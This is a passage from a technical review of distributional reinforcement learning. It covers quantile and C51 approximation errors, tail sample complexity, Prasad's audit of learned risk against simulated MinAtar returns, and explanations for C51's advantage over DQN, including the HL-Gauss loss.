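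C51 also widens the return distribution. On the standard grid, with a spacing of 0.4, a value that lands between two grid points adds up to 0.04 to the variance, or about 0.027 on average if values land evenly between grid points. Each later update multiplies the accumulated variance by γ² and adds more. With γ = 0.99, the total settles at about 1.3, so C51 can predict a standard deviation of nearly 1.2 in an environment with no randomness. Rowland and colleagues saw the same widening on a chain that ends in a two-peaked reward, although C51 otherwise fitted the distribution well. Their 2019 bound for C51 limits the average error in its stored probabilities to γ/(2(1 − γ)(K − 1)). With 51 grid values and γ = 0.99, this is 0.99, which is too loose to be useful for quantities between 0 and 1.

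Quantile agents avoid the added spread in deterministic environments, but they miss any part of the return distribution below their lowest quantile level, which is 1/(2K) for K quantiles. With 200 quantiles, that level is 0.25%, so a single 0.125% chance of losing 1,000 does not change the stored values. If all other returns are 0, this possible loss lowers the true mean by 1.25 and the true CVaR at 5% by 25.

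Missing tails can also change which action an agent picks when it chooses by mean return. In the five-state example described earlier, storing five quantiles instead of three corrects the choice, but Rowland and colleagues also give a version that produces the wrong choice for any fixed number of quantiles K. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(4K), and the other gives a certain reward of 1/(8K). The first has twice the mean, but a quantile agent values it at 0 and so picks the second.

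Naive expectile learning, which treats stored expectiles as possible returns, quickly loses the spread of the distribution. For example, a fair coin that pays 1 or −1 has expectiles of −0.8, 0 and 0.8 at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the agent treats these as three equally likely returns, the next update gives expectiles of −0.58, 0 and 0.58. Each such update reduces the spread by 27%, so after ten of them the outer values are about ±0.03.

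The 15-state chain experiments compared the learned values with 1,000 simulated episodes. Storing more expectiles made this naive method worse, but with the corrected method described earlier, it always brought the learned distribution closer to the true one.

### Where quantile learning converges

The bounds so far concern exact updates, which require known transition probabilities. Quantile temporal-difference learning, the tabular algorithm behind QR-DQN, uses sampled transitions instead. With m stored values per state, its update is the quantile regression step described earlier:

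θᵢ ← θᵢ + step size × (τᵢ − fraction of the values r + γθⱼ below θᵢ),

where the θⱼ are the next state's stored values.

Rowland and colleagues proved in 2024 that, with suitably decreasing step sizes, these estimates converge with probability 1 to the fixed points of the projected updates. Each update depends only on which values are larger, so one huge reward cannot move the estimates far. The proof requires only that rewards have a finite mean, while the usual proofs for learning average returns also require a finite variance. The result covers a fixed policy with values stored in a table. Whether it extends to policies that improve during learning, or to neural networks, remains an open question.

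There can be many fixed points. If a fair coin decides between returns of 0 and 10, every number from 0 to 10 is a median. In a two-state example with rewards of 2 and −1 and all transitions equally likely, the estimates kept moving within a small region without converging.

A fixed point can also include returns that never happen. In another two-state example, staying in the first state forever has probability zero, but would give a reward of 2 at every step, for a discounted return of 20 with γ = 0.9. With two stored values, the upper one settles at 20 because it is updated from its own value, and 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The agent therefore assigns 50% probability to a return it can never get. With 100 stored values, the overall fit is very good, but one value is still 20. Reversing the signs of the rewards and the rule for ties would make the lowest stored value −20. Anyone who reads that value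 as the 0.5% quantile would overestimate the risk.

For this reason, Rowland and colleagues do not measure accuracy by the worst quantile, whose error generally does not shrink as m grows. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that this error does shrink under stronger assumptions. They bound it by ω/(1 − γ), where ω is the most that any state's quantile function changes between two levels 1/(2m) apart. They assume that rewards have a continuous density that is positive over the whole reward range, so the returns have no gaps. A rare crash with a penalty far larger than any other creates a gap, and ω is then at least the size of that gap, however large m is.

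Even without gaps, ω can shrink very slowly. If the probability of a return within x of the worst possible one grows like x¹⁰, halving ω takes about 1,000 times as many quantiles.

### How many samples the tail needs

Sampling adds a second error to the approximation error. Even with 400 independent returns, there is a 37% chance that none falls below the 0.25% quantile.

Cheng and colleagues analyse an estimator that draws n samples of every action in every state, builds a model from them, and solves for its quantiles. The sampling error in the worst of the m quantiles is at most of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This follows roughly from the standard error of the fraction of samples below a quantile at level τ, which is √(τ(1 − τ)/n). Dividing by the density of returns at that point gives the error in the quantile. In the tails, the density can be as low as a multiple of τ(1 −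 τ), which makes the error proportional to 1/√(nτ(1 − τ)), or about √(2m/n) at the lowest level. With 200 quantiles, that is ten times the error at the median, so the lowest quantile needs 100 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

Storing ten times as many quantiles captures rarer outcomes, but it then takes about ten times as much data to keep the sampling error of the worst quantile constant.

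Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove the same rate for the sampled algorithm, √(m/T) after T updates of every state. Updates move an extreme quantile towards its target more weakly, but they are also less noisy, and the proof depends on analysing these two effects together. The rate requires a step size that falls like 1/t, with a starting scale that grows with m and depends on properties of the environment that a learning agent wouldn't normally know. With a constant step size, the time it takes for the effect of a bad starting value to fade grows in proportion to m.

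The weak pull matters when the estimate starts far from the truth. The 0.25% quantile of the five-outcome action is −20. With a step size of 0.01 and returns sampled directly, an estimate at −5 moves down by 0.01 × (0.02 − 0.0025) per sample on average, so it needs about 86,000 samples to reach −20. The median estimate needs about 2,000 samples to move from 0 to its correct value of 4. An agent that stops training early may therefore have a good median but a lowest quantile still close to where it started.

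The simulations in that paper followed the predicted rate closely, but they used one state, uniform rewards and seven quantiles, the lowest at 7%. The theory again assumes continuous rewards without gaps. For C51-style learning, earlier work had already established an optimal rate in the Wasserstein distance, according to the same paper. That rate bounds the average error, and converting it to a bound for CVaR brings back the factor of 1/α.

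Dynamic CVaR requires less information from the samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) applies the recursion given earlier, with fixed rewards and one number per state and action, so the samples need to capture only the worst next states, not the tail of the whole return.

If a simulator can start from any state, an evaluator can also choose where to sample. Bourigault and colleagues first take a small pilot sample of every state-action pair and estimate how much the randomness in each pair affects the final CVaR. They then take most of the remaining samples where the effect is largest. On CliffWalking, a small grid task with a cliff along the agent's route, this gave a mean squared error 76% lower than sampling complete episodes with the same number of transitions. On their tabular tasks, it needed between a quarter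 and half as many samples as complete episodes to reach the same accuracy.

They also point out a case where the tail needs no special treatment. If all returns below the maximum have a combined probability of less than α, then

CVaR = maximum − (maximum − mean)/α.

If a return is −100 with probability 3% and 0 otherwise, its mean is −3 and its CVaR at 5% is −3/0.05 = −60. An agent that learns only the mean could compute this CVaR by dividing by 0.05, but that would also multiply any error in the mean by 20.

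A pilot sample can miss a rare outcome, and the method then allocates too little of its budget to where the worst losses arise. Bourigault and colleagues saw this problem in early experiments with language-model workflows and added a version that allocates half of the main budget according to how often the policy visits each state. This helps only if the policy visits the dangerous states often enough for them to appear in the pilot sample. The method's guarantee holds for a fixed environment as the budget grows, but not uniformly as the rare events become rarer.

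## Audits: learned risk compared with simulated returns

The convergence proofs for quantile learning do not cover deep agents, so checking the accuracy of these agents' return distributions requires comparing them with returns from the simulator.

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Théate, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2021) includes an early comparison of this kind, using agents trained on a 7 × 7 grid with a target, a trap, and random moves and rewards. It plots the learned return distributions for one state next to simulated ones. The true distribution had separate peaks, which C51 roughly reproduced. QR-DQN, IQN and FQF (a successor to IQN) did not reproduce them, although all four agents had learned an optimal policy.

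Théate and colleagues attribute the lost peaks to an update that averages the quantiles of the possible next states instead of mixing their distributions. If a fair coin leads to a return of 0 or 10, averaging the quantiles predicts a guaranteed return of 5, which has the right mean but no risk. That explanation fits the quantile agent they built, but not QR-DQN or IQN, whose loss compares every estimate with every target value and can therefore learn both outcomes. It is unclear why those agents lost the peaks, and a plot of one state can't show how common the problem is.

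Prasad replaced such plots with a statistical audit in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, first published in July 2026. The main part of the audit covers 33 agents trained on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games with some built-in randomness.

### The excess Wasserstein gap

In each state, Prasad takes the two actions with the highest learned means and measures whether they trade off risk, meaning that each is better over some part of its return distribution. The measure is the excess Wasserstein gap:

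excess = W(Z₁, Z₂) − |E[Z₁] − E[Z₂]|,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average gap between the quantiles. For example, compare a sure reward of 0.5 with three gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Gap in the lower half | Gap in the upper half | Wasserstein distance | Difference in means | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 or 2.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
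| 0.5 or 2.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two gambles are worse than the sure reward in the lower half of the quantiles and better in the upper half. The third is not worse at any quantile, so the difference in means accounts for the whole distance. Prasad proves that the excess is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile. In that case, no CVaR level can favour the action with the lower mean.

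A positive excess does not mean that a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one would disagree. The excess between a sure 2 and an equal chance of 0 or 3 is 1, yet both agents would choose the sure 2 because it has the higher mean and the higher CVaR. The excess also gives little weight to rare disasters. If one action adds a 0.5% chance of losing 5 and offsets that loss elsewhere, the excess is at most 2 × 0.005 × 5 = 0.05. Because the excess compares two actions, it does not measure any danger they share.

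### Restarting the game

The audit of each agent has four steps.

1. Let the trained agent play, with 5% random actions, until it has visited 2,000 different states. Rank them by the learned excess.
2. Pick seven states from each of seven bands of the ranking, from the top 0.5% down to the bottom half. This gives 49 states, of which 14 lie in the top 2%.
3. For each state and each of the two actions, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies. Force the action, then let the agent play on without random actions until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
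4. Calculate the excess from the simulated returns, and compare it with noise and with the learned excess.

Prasad counts a trade-off as confirmed if the simulated excess is larger than noise would explain. Prasad estimates the noise by randomly splitting a single action's returns into halves and calculating the excess between the halves. A prediction counts as refuted if the learned excess is above the 97.5th percentile of the values Prasad gets by resampling the simulated returns. In many states, the prediction is neither confirmed nor refuted. Because each game involves many tests, Prasad uses a standard correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 10%.

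Neither test detects understated risk, because the refutation test catches only predictions that are too large and the confirmation test doesn't use the size of the prediction.

Two measurement errors spoiled earlier versions of the audit. In the first version, saving a copy of the game also copied its random number generator, so every restart replayed the same future. Prasad concluded that all the predicted risk was false, and noticed the error only because a game with randomly appearing objects never varied. Each copy now gets its own random seed.

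The second error made false predictions look true. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the excess between them is always above zero. With 200 restarts in one Breakout state, it averaged about 0.07 and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of trials. Noise alone was therefore enough to confirm two thirds of the predictions at a fixed threshold of 0.05. This noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of restarts, so 2,000 restarts lower the 5% cutoff from 0.22 to about 0.07, which is typically the smallest trade-off the final audit can detect.

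### Predicted trade-offs that do not exist

The simulations refuted between 40% and 95% of the strongest predictions, depending on the agent and the game.

| Agent | Runs | Breakout, top 2% | Seaquest, top 2% | Asterix, top 2% | Rest of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 15 | 84% | 84% | 66% | 5–20% |
| C51 | 9 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 5–16% |
| IQN | 9 | 64% | 79% | 40% | 7–8% |

The predictions in the rest of the ranking are smaller and therefore harder to refute, so their lower rates don't mean that they are better. Ranking by the learned excess also tends to put the largest errors at the top.

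The mismatch is clearest in the 20% of top Breakout states for QR-DQN where the agent could no longer reach the ball. All 2,000 simulated futures gave exactly the same return, yet the networks predicted wide distributions that differed between the two actions, with an excess of up to 0.44.

For QR-DQN, Prasad also shuffled each agent's predictions among its audited states, keeping their sizes and ranks. The simulations then refuted 81% of the top predictions, compared with 79% before shuffling, so the agents placed their strongest predictions no better than chance. The correlation between learned and simulated excess was also close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.08 for every agent and game. (A heading in the paper calls this an anti-correlation, which the numbers don't support.)

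Among the 1,617 states audited for the 33 agents, none had a confirmed trade-off once Prasad pooled the runs for each game, but the pooled test could have missed a small number of real ones. The noise test uses 200 random splits, so the smallest p-value it can give with the usual formula is 1/201, or 0.5%. For a group of 245 states, the correction for multiple testing accepts k results at that level only if 0.5% is no more than 10% × k/245, so k must be at least 13. Twelve clear trade-offs in a game would therefore also have produced a count of zero. For a single run of 49 states, three are enough, and three of the 15 QR-DQN runs had exactly three confirmations when Prasad tested each run separately. A few real trade-offs may exist, but far fewer than the agents predicted.

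More training did not lower the refutation rate. For QR-DQN on Breakout, it was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 agents, the score had almost no correlation with the refutation rate. The false predictions also differed between training runs. Given the same state, agents trained with other random seeds typically predicted only about 4% of the excess, whereas risk in the game itself would have been the same for all of them. Prasad attributes the false risk to the training process, in which each agent learns from its own estimates while its policy keeps changing.

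### Choosing the safer action

An inaccurate distribution could still rank two actions correctly. Prasad tested this in the top 2% of states, using only states where the two actions' simulated CVaRs at 10% clearly differed. The table shows how often each agent picked the safer action when it ranked actions by CVaR and when it ranked them by the mean.

| Agent | Breakout: CVaR / mean | Seaquest: CVaR / mean | Asterix: CVaR / mean |
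|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

With QR-DQN, ranking actions by CVaR helped in Breakout but hurt in Seaquest. In Breakout, the average loss of CVaR relative to always picking the safer action was 0.20 when ranking by CVaR and 1.36 when ranking by the mean. In Seaquest, the loss was 0.65 when ranking by CVaR and 0.30 when ranking by the mean. Prasad found nothing in the agents themselves that a user could use to predict which result to expect.

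The samples are small, with 27 to 35 states per game for QR-DQN and 14 to 18 for C51. For CVaR at 10%, the Seaquest result for QR-DQN is barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.045). The evidence is stronger for CVaR at 25%, where the agent picked the safer action only 24% of the time (p = 0.0008), but the calculation treats states from the same agent as independent.

Two actions can also differ in CVaR without any trade-off, because one may be better across the whole return distribution. The safer action then also has the higher true mean, and an agent that ranks actions by their means chooses the wrong one only if its learned means are inaccurate. Many of these states are probably like this, since the audit found so few trade-offs. QR-DQN's success in Breakout may therefore have little to do with how accurately it learned the tail.

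### A corridor with known risks

Prasad built a ten-step environment to check that the audit can detect real risk. The two-cell corridor used earlier is adapted from it. At each step, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or gamble on a fair coin for 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The stake g varies from step to step between 0 and 2, and the agent sees it in advance.

After Prasad trained three QR-DQN agents there, the audit confirmed trade-offs in 143 of 147 states, or 97%. The other four states had g = 0, where no trade-off exists. Confirmation depends only on the simulated returns, so this result validates the audit rather than the agents. In support of the agents, their learned excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the simulated excess, and ranking by CVaR picked the safer action at least 99% of the time.

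In a second version, the stakes were at most 0.4. The audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs at every stake, down to 0.05, so it would probably have detected similar ones in the games. The learned and simulated excess again rose together, with a correlation of 0.89, but the agents underestimated the trade-offs. At a stake of 0.4, the simulated excess averaged 0.35 and the learned excess 0.165; at 0.05, the averages were 0.045 and 0.014.

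So QR-DQN can learn which of several visible gambles is riskier. These gambles pay out immediately and have even odds, which makes them much easier to learn than a rare disaster that develops over many steps. Prasad notes that there is no ground truth for subtle risks that depend on a game's dynamics.

### How much risk the games contain

The main objection to the audit is that these games may offer almost no trade-offs between the two best actions, in which case finding none is unsurprising. Prasad accepts that the games partly explain why no predicted trade-off was confirmed, but replies that the refutations still hold, because an agent that predicts a large trade-off where the simulator shows none is wrong however much real risk the games contain.

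That reply holds for invented risk, and the Breakout states with only one possible return are enough to prove it. But the objection weakens the other evidence. If the true excess is close to zero everywhere, shuffling the predictions hardly changes how many fail, and their correlation with the simulated excess will also be close to zero. An agent that places real risk correctly in other environments could produce the same results here, so the shuffling test doesn't show that agents would misplace real risk.

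The games also provide little evidence about whether the agents miss risks, because the games contain so little risk. The 35 states per run from outside the top 2% could have revealed trade-offs that the agents overlooked, but the pooled tests confirmed none. A 0.5% chance of a large loss could still easily fall below the detection limit. It would also lie below the lowest of the 51 quantiles that these QR-DQN agents store, which is at about the 1% level.

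For someone who wants protection against disasters, missed risk matters more than false alarms, because an agent could pass an audit that checks only for false alarms and still fail to predict a ruinous loss. False alarms also do harm. A cautious agent that reacts to them gives up reward or, as in Seaquest, picks the more dangerous action.

### Attempts at repair

Prasad tried three repairs on each game, with three runs each. The first trained QR-DQN with the CVaR-greedy rule at the 25% level, both for choosing actions and in the updates. The simulations refuted 88–98% of the strongest predictions, a higher share than for the standard agent, so using the tail to make decisions did not make it more accurate.

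The second repair averaged the quantiles of five agents trained on the same experience. Compared with a single agent, this lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between networks, which fits the finding that each training run produces its own false risks. The ensemble also produced eight confirmed trade-offs in Breakout, but eight is the smallest nonzero number the correction can accept among 147 states, so a different result in one state could have reduced the count to zero.

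The third repair, recalibration, fits a rising curve from learned to simulated excess on some states and applies it to others. In the corridor, this preserved 98–99% of the real trade-offs. On the games, it shrank the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their size and left no real trade-offs. These results do not establish Prasad's conclusion that the networks are missing information and not just using the wrong scale. Where almost no trade-offs exist, the best correction shrinks every prediction towards zero, regardless of how much information about real risk the network might contain.

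Prasad also retrained the networks on simulated returns from about half of the audited states. This nearly halved the average error in other states, from a Wasserstein distance of 2.13 to 1.12, so the networks can represent the true distributions more closely than they do after ordinary training. But the share of refuted predictions in those states rose from 25% to 33%. The excess depends on a small difference between two distributions, so it can stay wrong even when the estimates of both improve.

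Prasad names conformal prediction as a possible repair but does not test it. This method uses errors on past data to set the width of an interval so that it covers new outcomes at a chosen rate. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to returns. In simulations with a 90% coverage target, its intervals were shorter and had better coverage than those of an earlier method. Such an interval can correct a distribution that is too narrow or too wide, but it does not show how bad the returns outside it are.

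### The pretrained Atari agents

The MinAtar agents are small, so Prasad also audited two QR-DQN agents from a public collection, trained on the full Atari versions of Breakout and Seaquest. For Breakout, the simulations refuted all 14 of the strongest predictions. The learned excess averaged 0.184 in those states, and the simulated excess was 0.000. For Seaquest, the simulations refuted only two of 14, because the predictions averaged 0.021 and were too small to test. Neither game had a confirmed trade-off among its 49 audited states.

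This test is weaker than the MinAtar audits. It covers one agent per game, and both agents were trained without "sticky actions", a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one. Prasad turned this setting on only for the audit, so the agents' predicted spread could not have come from the randomness it adds. The Breakout result shows that a high-scoring agent can predict spurious risk, but not how well such an agent learns risk that is present during training. Prasad tried to answer that question by training full Atari agents with sticky actions, but they did not reach competitive scores with the compute available, so the paper reports no audit of them.

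### Comparisons under one policy

Two other studies from 2026 measured the whole distribution instead of the difference between two actions. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated robot task and froze it. They then trained several networks to predict the policy's returns and compared the predictions with simulated returns for 1,578 state-action pairs. Freezing the policy removes one possible source of error, because the networks don't have to track returns that change with the policy.

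| Method | Typical distance from the simulated returns |
|---|---|
| C51 | 12.2 |
| CODAC | 16.4 |
| IQN | 16.7 |
| FlowIQN | 18.6 |
| Value Flows | 54.2 |

CODAC is another quantile method. FlowIQN, which Groom and colleagues propose, and Value Flows turn random noise into samples of the return. C51 was the most accurate, as it was in the grid world of Théate and colleagues. But we can't tell whether a distance of 12.2 is good enough for a particular use without knowing how widely the true returns vary.

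On the group of tasks that includes this one, Value Flows agents succeeded almost as often as IQN agents (57% versus 59%), even though Value Flows' learned distributions were more than three times as far from the simulated ones as IQN's. Groom and colleagues conclude that accuracy under a fixed policy does not fully predict performance.

They also tested risk directly in a small machine-replacement problem, with the aim of maximising CVaR at 10%. IQN and C51 both found policies with a CVaR of −18.50, compared with −20.08 for the risk-neutral policy. In this test, the networks learned from fresh simulated returns rather than their own estimates. Like Prasad's retraining experiment, the result suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the usual training targets.

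When transitions are random and the data contain only one next state for each observed step, FlowIQN averages the return quantiles of the possible next states and so understates the spread. Théate and colleagues described this kind of error in 2021. It did not arise in the robot tasks because their dynamics are deterministic.

In the second study, *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, then froze each policy and simulated its returns. To compare only the shapes of the learned and simulated distributions, they shifted both to the same mean. They measured the remaining distance (the square root of the average squared gap between quantiles) in standard deviations of the simulated returns.

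| Task | IQN | Haußmann and Kandemir's method |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 3.99 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 10.36 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A prediction with no spread would score exactly 1 on this scale, so IQN's distributions on Walker2d and Hopper were clearly worse than a single number. Hopper's distance of 10.36 is possible only if the predicted standard deviation is at least ten times the true one, so the agent predicted far more risk than its policy faced. IQN's task scores were still within 8% of those of SAC, a standard agent that learns only means.

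The error can also go the other way. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) compared predicted and simulated returns on a chain where only the last state gives a reward. With one training loss based on a Wasserstein distance, the learned distribution could collapse while its mean stayed similar to the means learned by methods that fitted the distribution well.

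### Catastrophes the agents miss

Haußmann and Kandemir also built a test for missed risk, which Prasad's games could not provide. In their chain, a risky first action has a small, known probability of causing a catastrophe, either immediately or two steps later. They compared their method with six others that store a return distribution as a set of equally likely values, much as QR-DQN does.

With 128 stored values, each represents a probability of about 0.8%. When the catastrophe had a probability of 0.5% and came two steps later, the six older methods' estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 100. Haußmann and Kandemir's method, which learns a smooth density instead, was within about 20%. The older methods needed enough stored values for roughly ten of them to represent the catastrophe, or about 2,000 for a probability of 0.5%. With 2,048 values, the best of them estimated the CVaR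 at 0.1% with an error of 0.30, compared with 6.9 for Haußmann and Kandemir's method.

The smooth density works poorly when returns take only a few distinct values, as in a game where the agent either dies or survives. In such a game, Haußmann and Kandemir's method does better with its own set of stored values, each of which again represents a fixed share of the probability.

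## Matched comparisons: why distributional agents score higher

C51 and DQN both choose actions by their mean return, yet C51 scores far higher on Atari. Bellemare and colleagues measured scores on 57 games relative to a human player's. C51 had a mean of 701% and a median of 178%, compared with 228% and 79% for DQN, and it beat DQN in 50 of the games. The researchers were surprised to see any difference, since both agents aim for the highest mean.

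A single game can greatly affect the mean score. The paper originally gave C51 a mean of 1,010% because some episodes of Atlantis had run past the usual 30-minute limit. Capping them lowered the mean by 309 points and left the median unchanged. Among agents trained under comparable conditions, the strongest mean-based agent had a median of 172%, almost level with C51. But that agent combined several other improvements to DQN that C51 did not use, so C51's lead over plain DQN still needs an explanation.

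Whether the scores are evidence about the tail depends on what that explanation is.

### Two learners with the same experience

*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares two learners. One stores the mean return for each state and action, and the other stores a distribution of returns. Both start with the same means and receive the same transitions. If their means stay equal after every update, they rank the actions identically, and learning the distribution cannot affect the score.

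One update of a C51-style table shows how the means stay equal. Suppose the grid values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the learner predicts a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability. It then receives a reward of 1 and moves to a state with the same predicted distribution. With γ = 0.9, the two possible returns become 1 and 2.8, and the projection splits the probability of 2.8 between 2 and 3. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 90% old estimate and 10% target.

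| Return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Projected target | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| New estimate | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 1.09 |

The other learner moves its stored mean of 1 a tenth of the way towards 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which also gives 1.09. The projection preserves the mean of every value it splits, and mixing two distributions averages their means, so the two learners' means match after every update. Lyle and colleagues proved this for several kinds of learner and found exceptions for others.

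| How the learner represents and updates distributions | Do the means stay equal? |
|---|---|
| Table, exact updates | Yes |
| Table, C51's projection, with a grid that covers every possible return | Yes |
| Table, sampled transitions, as in the example | Yes |
| Table, gradient steps on the cumulative probabilities | Yes, with a rescaled step size |
| Table, gradient steps on the probabilities themselves | Not always |
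| Linear function of fixed features, steps on the cumulative probabilities | Yes, if the predicted probabilities add up to 1 |
| Nonlinear function, such as a neural network | Not always |

Gradient steps on the probabilities can shift the mean even when it is already right. Suppose the learner predicts 0, 1 and 2 with probability one third each, and the target is 0 or 2 with probability one half each. Both means are 1, so a learner that stores only the mean does nothing. The loss here is the squared Cramér distance, which adds up the squared gaps between cumulative probabilities. Its gradient is 1/3 for the middle probability and zero for the other two, so a step of size 0.3 lowers the middle probability by 0.1 and the mean falls to 0.9. The probabilities no longer add up to 1. (The paper prints the gradient as −1/2, but its next line uses the correct size.)

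For C51-style learning in a table, these results rule out the idea that learning the distribution makes estimates of the mean less noisy or helps the agent find the best action. Lyle and colleagues confirmed this on a 12 × 12 grid, where a learner that updated cumulative probabilities performed identically to ordinary Q-learning when both used the same random seed. The results don't extend to QR-DQN, because quantile updates don't preserve the mean.

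### Linear features and neural networks

Lyle and colleagues then tested simplified agents on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot). The agents used fixed features of the state and learned only a linear layer on top. The simplified DQN learned faster than the simplified C51 on both tasks, and its lead was larger on Acrobot. With 80 features on CartPole instead of 624, the simplified DQN still solved the task, while the distributional agents did poorly.

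Like C51, a third agent, S51, predicts probabilities on a grid, but it is trained with the Cramér distance and has no softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into proper probabilities. According to the theory, the version of S51 that updates cumulative probabilities should have matched DQN, but it learned more slowly. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to starting values that did not add up to 1.

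The ranking changed when a two-layer neural network learned the features. C51 then generally learned faster than DQN, although both reached the same final performance. S51 struggled to reach that level on CartPole and fell far short of it on Acrobot. S51 also learns a distribution, so learning one was not enough to produce C51's advantage. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the early layers and from C51's softmax. Their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

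### Extra predictions

All outputs of a deep agent share hidden layers, so each output affects the features those layers learn. DQN has one output per action, while C51 has 51 per action. The additional outputs may work as auxiliary tasks, which are predictions an agent learns only because they improve its features.

In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) tested auxiliary tasks that involve no return distribution. They argue that because the policy keeps improving, an agent's features have to support a sequence of mean-return functions, and that features tuned to the current policy may fit the next one badly. They added outputs to Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. In one version, these outputs predicted the mean returns of the agent's earlier policies. In another, they tracked the current mean at different learning rates. Over 57 Atari games, with three runs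 per game, the added outputs roughly doubled the mean and median scores.

Dabney and colleagues also saved each network every 2 million frames and measured the error when they fitted a linear function of its features to the returns that later networks predicted. For the agent that predicted its earlier policies' returns, the correlation between this error and later scores was −0.995. For plain Double DQN it was −0.52, and for one other auxiliary task it was positive. They warn that the correlation does not establish a cause, since a better agent tends to have both better features now and better scores later.

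This makes it plausible that C51 and QR-DQN also benefit from additional predictions, but the main experiments include no distributional agent. The closest test added the learning-rate outputs to Rainbow, which already uses C51's loss. The mean score rose but the median did not change, so the benefits of the added outputs and C51's loss seem to overlap only partly.

An appendix to the same paper gives a reason why learned distributions might help with features, but it also implies that they can misstate risk. In an environment without randomness, each update mixes a little of the newest target into the old distribution. Dabney and colleagues prove that if the step size is small enough, every stored quantile equals some past target. Suppose an estimate starts at 0, the true return is always 10, and the step size is 0.05. After 50 updates towards 10, the estimated mean is 9.2, but the distribution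 still gives 0 a probability of 0.95^50, or 7.7%, so the estimated CVaR at 5% is 0. Such outdated values may keep the features useful for a range of policies, but the predicted risk comes entirely from the training history.

### A classification loss

C51 differs from DQN in its loss as well as its predictions. C51 learns by classification, while DQN learns the mean by regression, with a squared error or something close to it. A result from the original C51 paper suggests that the loss matters. Bellemare and colleagues trained a version with only two grid values, −10 and 10. The mean determines its single free probability, so this version carries no other information about the distribution, but it still beat DQN in three of five games. More grid values raised the scores further, so the loss alone may not account for the whole advantage.

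Outside reinforcement learning, Imani and White found in *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (2018) that a network can predict a number more accurately if the training target is first turned into a histogram. The network learns to predict the histogram using a cross-entropy loss, and the mean of the predicted histogram is its estimate of the number. Imani, Luedemann and colleagues studied the method again in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (2024) because nobody fully understood why it helps when only the mean matters.

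*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) used this loss to separate the effect of classification from that of learning the return distribution. Its agent, HL-Gauss, has the same kind of output as C51. For each transition, it computes DQN's ordinary single-number target and spreads it over the grid as a narrow bell curve of fixed width. A simpler version, Two-Hot, splits the target between the two neighbouring grid points.

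Suppose the reward is 0, the return from the next state is 0 or 10 with equal probability, the grid consists of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and there is no discounting. With accurate predictions for the next state, the three methods have these targets:

| Method | Target distribution | Mean | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 5 | 0 |
| Two-Hot | 5 (100%) | 5 | 5 |
| HL-Gauss | 5 (50%), 4 and 6 (23% each), 3 and 7 (2% each) | 5 | 3.5 |

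Two-Hot and HL-Gauss use only the mean of the return that follows the next step, so their targets are the same whether that return is certain to be 5 or only averages 5. They can capture randomness in the next step itself, because it makes the target vary from sample to sample. The rest of the spread in HL-Gauss's predictions comes from a setting that the programmer chose.

HL-Gauss outscored C51 on 60 Atari games, and C51 outscored agents trained with squared error. The order was the same for agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games. When a single large network learned to play 40 games, HL-Gauss scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result, which used C51. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that C51's success may owe more to its loss function than to modelling the return distribution.

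They ran further tests to find out which part of the method helps:

- A softmax output trained with a squared error brought no gain, so the form of the output is not the cause.
- Two-Hot scored below the squared error on the 60 games, so cross-entropy needs the smoothing over neighbouring values to be effective.
- Most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared when the agent only had to evaluate the fixed policy that had collected the data. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from coping with targets that move as the policy improves.
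- When random noise corrupted the recorded rewards, HL-Gauss lost less performance than the squared error.

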